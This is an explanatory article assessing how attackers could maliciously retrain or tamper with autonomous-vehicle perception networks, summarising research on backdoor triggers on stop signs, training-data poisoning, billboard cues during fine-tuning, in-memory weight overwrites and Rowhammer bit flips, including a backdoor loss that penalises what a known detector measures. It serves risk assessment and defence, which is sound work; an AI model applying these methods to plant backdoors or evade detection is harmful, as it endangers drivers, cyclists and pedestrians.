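# Malicious retraining of perception networks in autonomous vehicles: how misclassification becomes a hazard and how the risk is assessed

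## What a vehicle's perception network does and what malicious retraining changes

An autonomous vehicle's perception network is a neural network that turns camera images and other sensor data into labelled objects, such as a car, a cyclist or a stop sign. Much of the information the vehicle acts on comes from this network. Engineers train the network on example images instead of writing its rules by hand, and they can change its behaviour later by training it further. Malicious retraining is further training, by or for an attacker, that makes the network produce the errors the attacker wants. If the retrained network labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the car can run a junction even when its brakes, steering and route planner all work correctly.

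### From a camera frame to the brakes

The classical design is a chain of separate modules. Dede, Hamon and colleagues (2021) divide the chain into perception, planning and control in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a report for the European Union's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Kapse (2026) divides it further in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, with sensing before perception and prediction before planning.

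Suppose a car's front camera records one frame as the car nears a junction with a stop sign at the roadside and a cyclist crossing ahead. The software receives the frame as a grid of numbers, usually three colour values for each pixel. In detection, the network draws rectangles, called bounding boxes, around the parts of the image that probably contain an object. In classification, it gives each box a label from a list of classes that the developers fixed in advance. Some designs do these two jobs in separate stages, while others do both in a single pass, such as the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family.

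A single frame does not show how the cyclist is moving. Tracking software therefore assigns the cyclist an identifier that is meant to stay with them from frame to frame, and estimates their heading and speed.

Many vehicles combine camera data with data from other sensors, a step called sensor fusion. Lidar times laser pulses to build a 3D point cloud. Radar measures distance and speed, and keeps working in rain and fog. Gupta and Passerone (2026) point out in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* that the stage at which the streams merge matters for security. If the software merges raw data or partly processed features, a disturbance in one stream can spread into the combined data before anything has checked it. If it merges only the finished results from each sensor, it can still compare them, but it loses some of the benefit of processing all the data together.

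Other sensors protect a cyclist from a wrong camera label better than they protect against a misread stop sign. Lidar points and a radar speed reading show a moving body in the road whatever label the camera network has given it. Lidar can register a stop sign as a flat plate on a pole, but it has no colour information. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, assigns the reading of street signs and traffic light colours to the cameras. A stored map may also list the sign, unless a road crew has only just installed it.

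From here on, the software works with objects instead of images. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the remaining steps: the prediction module forecasts where each road user will be over the next several seconds, the planning module computes a safe and comfortable trajectory, and the control module converts it into steering, throttle and braking commands.

According to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), the interfaces between these modules often carry only selected descriptors, such as position, velocity and acceleration, and errors build up from stage to stage. Kapse similarly criticises detectors that output a box and a class label and drop the rest of the scene. A planner that receives "speed limit sign, 30 metres ahead" has no image to check the label against. Kapse gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and potentially a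 collision, but this is an illustration, not a measured result.

Some makers no longer build vehicles this way. Tesla replaced its driving stack with a single network in 2024, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Wayve and Waabi as following the same end-to-end approach, in which one network takes in raw sensor data and puts out steering commands. Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar, though it has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells the competing design. The difference matters for malicious retraining because a pure end-to-end network may produce no label to inspect, and retraining it would alter the driving directly. Waymo's own system falls between the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and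 still produces explicit objects alongside richer learned features, and a separate onboard layer that checks the resulting trajectories.

### Whether a human can step in

A wrong braking or steering command does less harm if somebody in the car can override it. The usual scale for how much of the driving is automated comes from the engineering body SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation).

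Up to level 2, a human is driving, even if the car steers and brakes by itself for long stretches. The driver has to watch the road and, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, "be prepared to take control at any time". At level 3, the system does all the driving under limited conditions, and the person at the wheel becomes the "fallback-ready user", as Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* lists the role, who has to respond when the system prompts them. At level 4, the system has to cope even if no human responds, but only in the conditions its maker designed it for. At level 5, it has to do so everywhere. Waymo's robotaxis operate at level 4.

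An SAE level describes the feature in use at that moment, so the same car can be at level 2 on one road and level 0 on the next. It also describes the role that the design expects of the human, whatever the human actually does. Under SAE's definition, a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. At level 2, the driver is therefore supposed to catch perception errors but may not do so. The supervised systems that Nebot and Berrio Perez call "L2++" rely most on this supervision, since the car does all the driving on most trips and the driver only monitors.

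Level 3 has its own vulnerability to misclassification because the human waits for the system to request a takeover. If the network gives a wrong label with a high score, the system has no obvious reason to issue that request.

### How an image becomes a class score

The convolutional neural network, or CNN, is the standard network for recognising images and the one used in most published attack research. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of numbers. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each filter number by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products, and moves on to the next patch. The total is high wherever the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. A layer has many filters, and each produces a new, simplified image showing where its pattern occurs.

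The next layer applies its own filters to those simplified images, so it can respond to combinations of edges. Later layers can respond to whole shapes. In the typical design that Dede and colleagues illustrate, the intermediate images become smaller and more numerous from layer to layer, and the last layer converts them into one score per class. A final calculation turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If "stop sign" gets 0.96 and "speed limit" gets 0.03, the network outputs "stop sign".

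The numbers in the filters and the final layers are called weights. A network has millions of them or more, and together with the layout of the layers they determine what it outputs for a given input. Newer perception systems also use transformers, a different layout that relates distant parts of an image to one another, but their weights must be trained too.

Training is the search for good weights. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2019), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced many readers to tampered networks, write it in one line:

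$$\Theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\big(F_{\Theta}(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th training image, $z_i$ is its label, and $S$ is the number of training images. $\Theta$ (theta) stands for all the network's weights, and $F_{\Theta}(x_i)$ for the class probabilities that the network with those weights produces from $x_i$. The loss function $\mathcal{L}$ expresses the gap between the network's output and the label as a single number. $\sum$ adds up the losses over all the images, $\arg\min$ means "the weights that make this total smallest", and $\Theta^{*}$ denotes those weights.

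A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled class. If the label is "stop sign", the loss is about 0.1 when the network gave that class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gave 0.1. Nobody can solve the minimisation exactly for a large network, so a training program works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that does, and repeats this many times.

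The trainer supplies the labels $z_i$, and training adjusts the network to match them whether they are right or wrong. An engineer can't find readable rules in the resulting weights, such as a line that deals with stop signs, so makers judge a network mainly by its accuracy on separate, labelled test images.

### Why makers retrain

Makers rarely start from random weights. Instead, they fine-tune an already trained network by continuing to train it on new examples, often adjusting all the weights slightly or replacing only the last few layers. This works because the early filters, which respond to edges and simple shapes, are useful for almost any image task. When *BadNets* was published, training a large network from scratch could take weeks on many processors, while Gu and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning took a few hours on one.

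One reason to retrain a perception network is to prepare it for a new place. In *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), which announces driverless operations in five more American cities, Waymo says it compares its driving in each city with a proven baseline, refines its AI for local peculiarities where necessary, and ships the changes in regular software releases. It adds that it finds fewer such peculiarities with each city. London may present new ones. Koopman's *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* reports months of testing there ahead of a planned launch, and the vehicles have to learn more than driving on the left.

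New sensors are another reason to retrain a network. The sixth-generation system that Waymo (2026) announced in February has redesigned lidar and radar and fewer than half as many cameras as before, now 17-megapixel ones. The company plans to fit the system to more than one vehicle model. Different cameras in different positions produce different pixel values for the same street, so a network trained on the old images may need adjusting to the new ones.

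Known errors can also lead to retraining, which is Waymo's routine response to driving problems. Its systems flag a problem in the driving records, automatic labelling tools categorise the relevant data, engineers retrain the models, and simulation tests the result before release. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis whose software reportedly could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). At the end of November all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles were under recall because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A recall alone does not prove that anyone retrained a network, because a repair can also consist of new maps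 or ordinary code.

Many software releases change the network's weights for legitimate reasons, so a defender cannot treat a changed weights file as a sign of an attack.

### What makes retraining malicious

Malicious retraining uses the same procedure for a different purpose. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who specifies a network's layout and receives trained weights from an outside trainer. A dishonest trainer returns different weights, $\Theta^{adv}$, instead of the honestly trained $\Theta^{*}$. The network has the same layout, number of weights and speed as an honestly trained one, and differs only in the values of its weights. Gupta and Passerone use a wider term, "logic corruption", which covers compromised training and fine-tuning as well as direct tampering with the weights. Editing weights by hand is not retraining, strictly speaking, but it leaves the defender with the same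 problem, a network that no longer matches what its maker intended.

Malicious retraining differs from an adversarial example, which is an input altered so that an untampered network mislabels it. In both cases, an observer may see a car misread a stop sign with a sticker on it. An attacker using an adversarial example leaves the weights untouched and has to find a pattern that exploits a weakness already in the network. An attacker who retrains the network creates the weakness, and so can choose almost any sticker, including, as Gu and colleagues note, a less noticeable one. A defender who has a trustworthy copy of the network can run the same image through both copies. If the trustworthy copy makes the same mistake, the sticker is probably enough to explain it. If only the suspect copy fails, the weights need investigating.

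Data poisoning, one way to carry out malicious retraining, is the alteration of training data so that whoever trains on it produces a faulty network. The attacker changes some of the $x_i$ or $z_i$ in the formula and leaves the minimisation to the maker, who may be entirely honest. *Bait and Switch* (2020) describes an extreme case, in which a maker retrains a traffic signal classifier because the signals in a new town look different. The human labeller records every signal correctly. The attacker only places billboards near some of the signals, and the network learns to treat the billboard pictures as evidence for stop or go. An attacker who controls the training process does not need poisoned data and can change the training settings or the weights directly.

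Malicious retraining can have three outcomes, whatever the attacker's method. The network may become less accurate overall, so that it mislabels many kinds of ordinary objects more often than before. It may acquire a class confusion, so that it regularly labels objects of one class, such as stop signs, as another while handling the remaining classes much as it did before. Or it may carry a backdoor, a planted confusion that appears only when a mark or pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, is in view.

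## Listing the ways an attacker could change the network

To judge the risk of lost accuracy, class confusion or a backdoor, a defender has to know where an attacker could cause one. Developers set a network's initial weights themselves or download them, then train them on data. A software update delivers the weights to the vehicle, and the vehicle's computer copies them from storage into working memory whenever it starts. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages, but each requires different access.

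The number of vehicles affected depends mostly on when the attacker changes the network's weights. If this happens before the maker releases them, every vehicle that installs the release gets the changed network, which for Waymo could mean thousands of vehicles. After the release, the attacker usually has to get into vehicles one at a time.

### Outsourced training and downloaded networks

An outside trainer supplies the network's weights, so it can change them without breaking in. To use this route, anyone else would have to bribe one of the trainer's employees or take over its servers. Gu and colleagues showed in the laboratory that a dishonest trainer could return a traffic sign network with a backdoor.

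A downloaded network gives a similar opportunity to an attacker who has never dealt with the maker. The attacker publishes a tampered network, or replaces the copy in a public repository, and waits for developers to build on it. One tampered network could reach several makers, because they may all start from the same download. The tampering has to survive each maker's fine-tuning, and Gu and colleagues found that a backdoor could partly do so. The attacker doesn't need the original training data. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), Liu, Ma and colleagues planted backdoors in finished networks without it.

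A maker could close both routes by training from random weights on its own machines, but this would take longer than fine-tuning, and attackers could still target its staff and servers.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who cannot alter the training process may still be able to alter the training data. The crudest method is to add wrong labels, which *Bait and Switch* describes as easy for a human audit to find, though this assumes that someone carries out an audit. Automatic labelling tools, such as those Waymo uses, replace human labellers who might be dishonest, but they also leave fewer people to notice a wrong label.

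A subtler attacker alters the training images and leaves the labels unchanged. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong, 2025) tests one such method, the error-minimising attack, which adds a different faint pattern to the images of each class of sign. The network can then score almost perfectly in training by learning the patterns, so training does little to teach it what the signs look like. It fails on the road because real signs don't carry the patterns.

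In the notation of the training formula given earlier, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\Theta}\;\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{S}\mathcal{L}\big(F_{\Theta}(x_i+\delta_i),\,z_i\big)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to the pixels of image $i$, and $\epsilon$ is a cap that keeps the change faint. Both minimisations push the loss down. An attacker who makes an adversarial example does the reverse and looks for pixel changes that raise the loss on the correct label.

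Hapuarachchi and colleagues used a German dataset with 43 classes of traffic sign and a Chinese one with 58. They varied the cap, measured on the 255-step scale of pixel brightness, and tested each network on clean images.

| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy on German signs | Accuracy on Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean training) | 99.90% | 98.56% |
| 4 steps | 52.10% | 70.26% |
| 8 steps | 22.38% | 45.44% |
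| 16 steps | 10.6% | 25.18% |

People can barely see the pattern at 4 steps, but it becomes slightly visible at 16. The attacker therefore has to choose between doing more damage and staying hidden.

All these figures come from training sets in which every image was poisoned. When the researchers poisoned only 95% of the images, accuracy stayed above 90%. In the German set, the remaining 5% is about 1,570 clean images, apparently enough for the network to learn what the signs look like. An attacker would therefore have to supply almost the whole dataset, which could happen if a maker trained on a single public collection. A maker that added a modest amount of its own driving footage would probably defeat this attack.

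Other results in the study also favour the defender. Converting the German training images to greyscale restored accuracy to above 99% at the two weaker settings, and adding further colour changes restored it to 96.05% at the strongest. A small detector network distinguished poisoned images from clean ones more than 99% of the time, although the researchers had trained it on examples of the same attack.

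### Fine-tuning in a new city

*Bait and Switch* describes a billboard attack that needs much less control over the data and no access to any computer. The paper tests the attack in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a CNN that classifies traffic signals as red, yellow or green. After training in one simulated town, the network correctly classified 99.57% of test images from that town but only 65.51% of those from a second town, so its developer had good reason to fine-tune it there. Fine-tuning without an attack raised accuracy in the second town to 98.25%, even with billboards beside the signals.

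In the poisoned version, billboards beside some or all of the second town's 37 signals showed a picture of an animal that changed with the signal, one animal for each colour. After the fine-tuning, the attacker swapped the pictures so that each colour appeared with an animal the network had learned to link with a different colour. Accuracy fell to 77% with billboards at 3 signals, 62% with 18, and 33.89% with all 37, which is about what guessing among three colours would achieve.

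The false cue also worked in places where the network had not learned it. When the attacker put the test billboards at different signals from those used in training, poisoning 3 signals still cut accuracy to 85%, and poisoning 18 cut it to 63%. Fine-tuning only the last layers, a common way to save computation, weakened the attack a little. With 18 signals poisoned, accuracy at those signals was 73.66% when about a fifth of the weights could change and 62.41% when all of them could.

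Three signals, 8% of the town's total, were enough, whereas in the traffic sign study even 95% was too little. This is probably because the two attackers have different goals. The error-minimising attack fails if the network learns the real signs, which takes only a few clean images. The billboard attacker only needs the network to give some weight to the animals, even if it also learns the real signals, because the attacker can later display a misleading picture. This makes the attack closer to a backdoor than to a general loss of accuracy. It can reach every vehicle that receives the fine-tuned network, but it does harm only where the attacker has a billboard.

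The experiment made the attack somewhat easier, however. The network received the camera view with the billboard in it, while a system that first crops tightly around the signal would exclude most of the billboard. The attacker also needs to know where and when the maker is collecting data, and must keep the billboards synchronized with the signals throughout. Fine-tuning on data from many cities at once would dilute the false cue. The study did not test the attack on real streets.

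### Software updates and storage in the vehicle

An attacker can use the update channel to send finished weights to the whole fleet without tampering with the training data or the training process. They would need to control the maker's release servers, or somebody who can approve a release, and get past the vehicle's check that an update comes from its maker. The machine-learning experiments do not test this break-in, which is an ordinary software security problem. The attacker could use weights from any of the training attacks.

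To change the copy of the network stored in a vehicle, an attacker needs write access to that vehicle's disk. They might get it through physical access in a workshop or through a remote break-in. The altered file survives a restart and lasts until an update replaces it. Each successful attack changes only one car, unless the same remote break-in works on every car of that model.

To plan a precise change to existing weights, an attacker also has to know their values. Keeping them secret offers limited protection. In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) point out that an attacker can obtain another copy of the same product and recover the network from it. Anyone can buy a car sold to the public, but a robotaxi that stays in its operator's possession is harder to obtain.

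### Overwriting weights while the network runs

Costales and colleagues changed the copy of the network in working memory and left the stored file alone. They retrained a small selection of weights in advance, then wrote the new values over the old ones while the network was running.

One attack targeted a network that turns a road image directly into a steering angle, using about 2.1 million weights in ten layers. The attack changed ten weights in each layer, or about 0.005% of the total, so that a small trigger pattern in the corner of the image would make the network steer right. The altered network gave the attacker's chosen output on 99.73% of images with the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary images rose slightly, from 98.05% to 98.62%.

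These percentages are high partly because the researchers counted any steering angle within 30 degrees of the target as correct. By that measure, the unmodified network already gave the attacker's intended answer on 33.16% of the triggered images. A much smaller steering error can take a car out of its lane, so 98.62% does not show that the car would still drive well. Changing ten weights per layer was not enough on a network that reads handwritten digits, where the trigger worked only 24.25% of the time and ordinary accuracy fell from 99.24% to 88.15%. With a hundred weights per layer, the trigger worked 98.60% of the time.

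The attacker in this study has administrator rights on the computer that runs the network. In a car, someone with those rights might be able to interfere with the driving software directly. Costales and colleagues argue that changing the weights instead has an advantage for the attacker, because investigators can eventually work out what malicious code was meant to do but may never work out what altered weights were meant to do. Their demonstration software ran on ordinary Windows and Linux systems.

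### Flipping single bits without retraining

Another group of attacks needs neither administrator rights nor retraining. Working memory stores bits as small electrical charges in rows of cells. If a program accesses the same rows repeatedly at very high speed, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, allows a program to change data it has no permission to write, including another program's network weights. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, presented what they describe as the first complete backdoor attack of this kind on actual hardware.

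Early versions of the attack had to flip many specific bits, which is hard because only a few cells in any memory chip flip easily. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number to one with an attack called OneFlip. A full-precision network stores each weight as a 32-bit number, and flipping one bit can turn 0.75 into 1.5. The researchers looked for a weight in the last layer where such a jump hardly affects how the network classifies ordinary images, then computed a trigger that makes the network depend heavily on that weight.

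On German traffic signs, the network's accuracy fell by only 0.16 percentage points from 90.85%, and Li and colleagues got the label they wanted on 99.35% of images with the trigger. When they left the network unchanged and added a single adversarial pattern to every image, they succeeded 28.54% of the time, so most of the attack's success depended on the flipped bit. A similar attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* had an average success rate of 98.9% on other image datasets.

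Li and colleagues blended their triggers into small digital images, which is easier than putting a sticker on a sign and photographing it from a moving car. Their attacker also has to know the network's weights and run a program on the machine that runs the network.

The method proved less dependable in later tests. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated OneFlip with memory modules from three manufacturers, using networks that sort everyday images into ten classes. Hammering also flipped untargeted bits. With the smaller of two networks, OneFlip performed well on one module, but on another, ordinary accuracy fell from 90.21% to 64.2% and the trigger worked only 66.7% of the time. The larger network lost at least 18 points of accuracy on every module. A maker would notice damage on that scale much more easily than a loss of 0.16 points.

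Roy and colleagues then designed their own attack around the unwanted flips. They mapped which cells flip in a given module, then chose a set of changes that together created the backdoor. The trigger worked about 90% of the time on all three modules, and accuracy stayed above 83%. The map differs even between modules of the same type, so an attacker would have to repeat the preparation for each vehicle. The flipped bits exist only in working memory and disappear when the computer reloads the network. This limits how long the attack lasts, but also means that an investigator who reloads the network from disk will examine a clean copy.

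### Rowhammer on graphics processors

Many neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 made for workstations. They searched four blocks of its memory for 30 hours each and found eight bits they could flip. Flipping one bit cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image network, from 80.26% to 0.08%, and four other networks failed in the same way.

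These results are worst cases, because the researchers tried 50 positions of the network in memory for each bit and reported the most damaging one. They tested four of the eight bits, and flipping two of those changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point at every position. The card's optional error correction, which repairs single flipped bits, was off. The researchers found no flips when they ran the same search on an A100 data-centre GPU and a laptop RTX 3080.

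GPUHammer and OneFlip each need one flipped bit, but the damage from GPUHammer is easier to notice. It can reduce a network's accuracy to 0.08%, so the network mislabels nearly everything. The maker or passengers would notice within seconds, though that may still be too late if the vehicle is moving fast. OneFlip plants a backdoor, and the altered network can still pass every ordinary test.

Several groups extended the GPU attack in 2026. In May, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used bit flips on the same type of card to let an ordinary program read and write all of the GPU's memory and then take control of the whole computer. In one demonstration, altering a single instruction in the software library that does a network's arithmetic cut accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. A defender who checked only the weights would have found nothing wrong, because this change left them untouched.

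Error correction, which NVIDIA recommended, would have stopped these attacks. In September, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that it is not enough. With error correction off, the new attack produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 in the GPUHammer experiments. With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same small group of bits, which is more than error correction can repair. With error correction on, the attack crashed the card about once an hour on average, and a program could still gain unauthorized control.

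*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the November attack, which also targets ordinary working memory. The attacker needs to know only the network's layout, not its weights. Quantised networks store most weights as small whole numbers to save memory and time, but they keep a few numbers at higher precision, and flipping almost any bit in those does great damage. On a real server, the attack brought the typical accuracy of ten networks, none of which reads traffic signs, to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing.

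Abumandour and colleagues also let the owner keep fine-tuning six of the networks during the attack. The accuracy of four still fell to the level of random guessing in every run, and that of the other two dropped from over 94% to averages of 16.4% and 24.6%. Frequent retraining by the maker is therefore little protection against this kind of damage. Planting a backdoor is harder, since both Roy and colleagues' attack and OneFlip require the exact weights.

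### Vehicle computers and real incidents

None of these studies tried its memory attack on a vehicle's computer. Li and colleagues used two desktop PCs, Roy and colleagues used one, and the GPU attacks ran on workstation cards. A different type of memory would not necessarily protect a vehicle. *GPUBreach* cites earlier Rowhammer attacks on LPDDR, the low-power memory common in phones and other compact devices.

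The need to run a program on the same machine is probably a greater obstacle. The bit-flip studies mostly concern attacks on cloud servers and similar systems, where strangers share hardware. A car's perception computer is not normally shared this way, so an attacker would first have to get a program onto it. Rowhammer could then turn that limited access into control over the network's output.

Makers may be more exposed during training if they rent shared servers. Li and colleagues note that a bit flipped in the final stage of training would become a permanent part of the saved network. That flip could reach the whole fleet, whereas a flip in a single car would affect that car until its next restart. They tested DeepVenom, an earlier attack that works during fine-tuning, on the traffic sign network. It needed about 32 flips and reached an attack success rate of 97.33%.

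All this evidence comes from simulators, image collections and general-purpose computers, so it does not show whether anyone has maliciously retrained the network of a vehicle in service. A real case could also be hard to recognise, so even a long record without known cases would be weak evidence that nobody has tried. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, flipped bits disappear on a restart, and a badly chosen set of training images can cause the same mistakes as a poisoned one.

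| Route | Access the attacker needs | Reach of one success | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced training | Be the trainer, or control its staff or servers | Every vehicle that receives the network | Laboratory backdoors (Gu and colleagues) |
| Downloaded network | Publish a network or replace a published copy | Vehicles of every maker that builds on it, if the change survives fine-tuning | Laboratory backdoors (Gu and colleagues; Liu and colleagues) |
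| Collected and labelled data | Alter images or labels; for the error-minimising attack, nearly the whole dataset | Every vehicle that receives the network | Traffic sign datasets (Hapuarachchi and colleagues) |
| Fine-tuning after deployment | Place objects where the maker collects data | Every vehicle with the fine-tuned network, but only near the attacker's objects | Driving simulator (*Bait and Switch*) |
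| Update channel | Control a release and pass the vehicle's checks | Every vehicle that installs the update | Not tested in these experiments |
| Storage in the vehicle | Write to the vehicle's disk | One vehicle, or more if a remote break-in is repeatable | Not tested in these experiments |
| Running memory, direct overwrite | Administrator rights and knowledge of the weights | One vehicle, until the network reloads | Steering network on an ordinary computer (Costales and colleagues) |
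| Running memory, bit flips | A program on the same machine; a backdoor also requires the weights | One vehicle, until the network reloads | Desktop PCs, workstation GPUs and a server (Li and colleagues; Roy and colleagues; *GPUHammer*; Abumandour and colleagues) |

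## Working out what retraining can make the network do

An attacker who can reach the training data or the weights must still get the network to make the intended errors while doing everything else well enough for the maker to accept it. How far these aims conflict depends on the error. A general loss of accuracy is hard to hide, but a backdoor may barely reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

### The attacker's two-part loss

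Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, treat a backdoor as a case of training one network for two conflicting tasks, each with its own loss. In the notation of the training formula given earlier, the attacker looks for the weights

$$\Theta^{adv}=\arg\min_{\Theta}\left[(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\mathcal{L}\big(F_{\Theta}(x_i),z_i\big)+\alpha\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\mathcal{L}\big(F_{\Theta}(\tilde{x}_j),\tilde{z}_j\big)\right]$$

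The first part is the honest training loss, averaged over $S$ ordinary images with correct labels. The second part is the same loss averaged over the attacker's $B$ images, where $\tilde{x}_j$ is an image and $\tilde{z}_j$ is the label the attacker wants for it. The balance $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the formula describes honest training, and as $\alpha$ rises, the network makes more of the errors the attacker wants but becomes less accurate on ordinary images.

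The outcome depends on which images the attacker mislabels. Mislabelling ordinary images of every class lowers the network's overall accuracy. Labelling ordinary stop signs as "speed limit" produces a class confusion. Giving that label to stop signs that carry a trigger produces a backdoor.

The first two choices set the two parts of the loss directly against each other, because the network receives the same kind of image with two different labels. Suppose both parts contain only the same stop sign, with the correct label in the first part and "speed limit" in the second. If the network gives "speed limit" the probability $p$ and "stop sign" the remainder, the total loss is

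$$-(1-\alpha)\ln(1-p)-\alpha\ln p$$

which is smallest when $p=\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.3$ the network gives "speed limit" a probability of 30% and still outputs "stop sign". Once $\alpha$ passes 0.5, it outputs "speed limit" for this sign every time, including in the maker's tests. An attacker who controls the labels can remove the correctly labelled stop signs from the first part, which makes training easier but leaves the error just as visible.

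A class confusion can still be hard to see in the network's overall accuracy. If stop signs make up 2% of the test images and the network gets all of them wrong, overall accuracy falls by at most 2 points. General damage is easier to notice because it shows up in overall accuracy, which is the first thing a maker checks.

A backdoor avoids most of the conflict. A stop sign with a sticker and one without are different images, so the same weights can produce a different label for each and keep both parts of the loss small. But the trigger has to be rare in ordinary traffic because, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out, the two tasks contradict each other on every ordinary image that contains it.

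An attacker who only poisons the data sets $\alpha$ indirectly. Normal training counts every image equally, so $\alpha$ is the poisoned share of the dataset, $B/(S+B)$. When Gu and colleagues increased the share of marked images in a dataset of handwritten digits, the trigger worked more often, but the network also made more mistakes on clean digits. A share of 10% was enough for the attack to work.

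An attacker who controls the training can try several values of $\alpha$ and keep the best network. A badly chosen value produces a network that fails to learn either the backdoor or its ordinary task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's method therefore recalculates the balance between the two losses during training. It can also include a third loss that penalises the signs a known detection method measures, so an attacker who knows how the maker tests can train the network to pass.

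### Why one network can satisfy both parts

Gu and colleagues start from a design that would make the attack easy. One network classifies the sign, a second detects the trigger, and a final layer outputs the attacker's label when the second network finds the trigger. But the maker has usually fixed the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a network and must retrain the existing weights to detect the trigger as well.

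Planting a backdoor takes spare capacity, which *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) defines formally. Its "memorization capacity" is roughly the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a type of classifier can memorise while still classifying correctly. The paper proves that data poisoning can plant a backdoor if and only if this capacity, measured on images with possible triggers, is above zero. If the capacity is at least $k$, an attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once. This gives manufacturers little practical help, because a network large enough to handle varied road scenes almost certainly has some spare capacity.

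Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, give a simplified account of where the backdoor fits. The last layer of a network receives a list of numbers, $h$, that summarises the image, and computes a score for class $c$ by multiplying $h$ by that class's weights, $w_c$. Suppose the trigger adds a further pattern, $t$, to the list, and malicious retraining changes the weights by $\Delta_c$. The score then changes by

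$$\Delta_c\cdot h \ \text{ on an ordinary image,}\qquad \Delta_c\cdot h+\Delta_c\cdot t \ \text{ on a triggered one.}$$

If the trigger pattern does not overlap with the patterns that ordinary images produce, the attacker can choose a $\Delta_c$ that responds to $t$ and barely responds to $h$. Scores for ordinary images then stay nearly the same, while scores for triggered images move as far as the attacker likes. The proof assumes this separation, but a real network only approximates it. Where the patterns overlap, the backdoored network loses some accuracy on clean images.

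Gu and colleagues found signs of this separation inside their altered networks. In the digit networks, a few filters in the first layer responded specifically to the trigger. The traffic sign networks had no such filters, perhaps because signs appear at many sizes and angles. In their last convolutional layer, however, three groups of neurons (units that each compute one number) became active only when the trigger was in view.

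### Stickers on traffic signs

The digit experiments showed that an attack could leave accuracy on clean digits almost unchanged. Gu and colleagues trained one network to classify each marked digit as the next digit up. It misclassified 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the attack, and gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of marked digits.

The next experiment used a detector that finds traffic signs in images from a car's camera. Its training set was 8,612 American images with three broad classes: stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a picture about the size of a sticky note at the bottom of the sign. Three altered networks were trained, each with a different picture, to label stop signs carrying the trigger as speed limit signs.

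| Network | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed limit signs | Marked stop signs labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | Not reported |
| Trigger: yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Trigger: bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Trigger: flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A maker who looked only at the averages would have little reason to reject any of these networks, and one of them scored better than the honest network. The averages hide a drop of 3.6 to 12 points in accuracy on clean speed limit signs, a class the attacker was not trying to damage. Accuracy on clean stop signs, the target of the attack, stayed within 2 points of the honest network's 89.7%.

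In another version, Gu and colleagues gave each marked sign a randomly chosen wrong label. The network's average accuracy was 86.4% on clean signs and 1.3% on marked signs. Guessing among three classes would have been right about a third of the time, so the network had learned to recognise the sign and avoid the correct answer. The sticker alone lowered the honestly trained network's accuracy by 8 points, to 82.0%.

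In most of these tests, the researchers added the stickers to images by computer. As a check, they put a real yellow sticky note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence, but this check used only one photograph.

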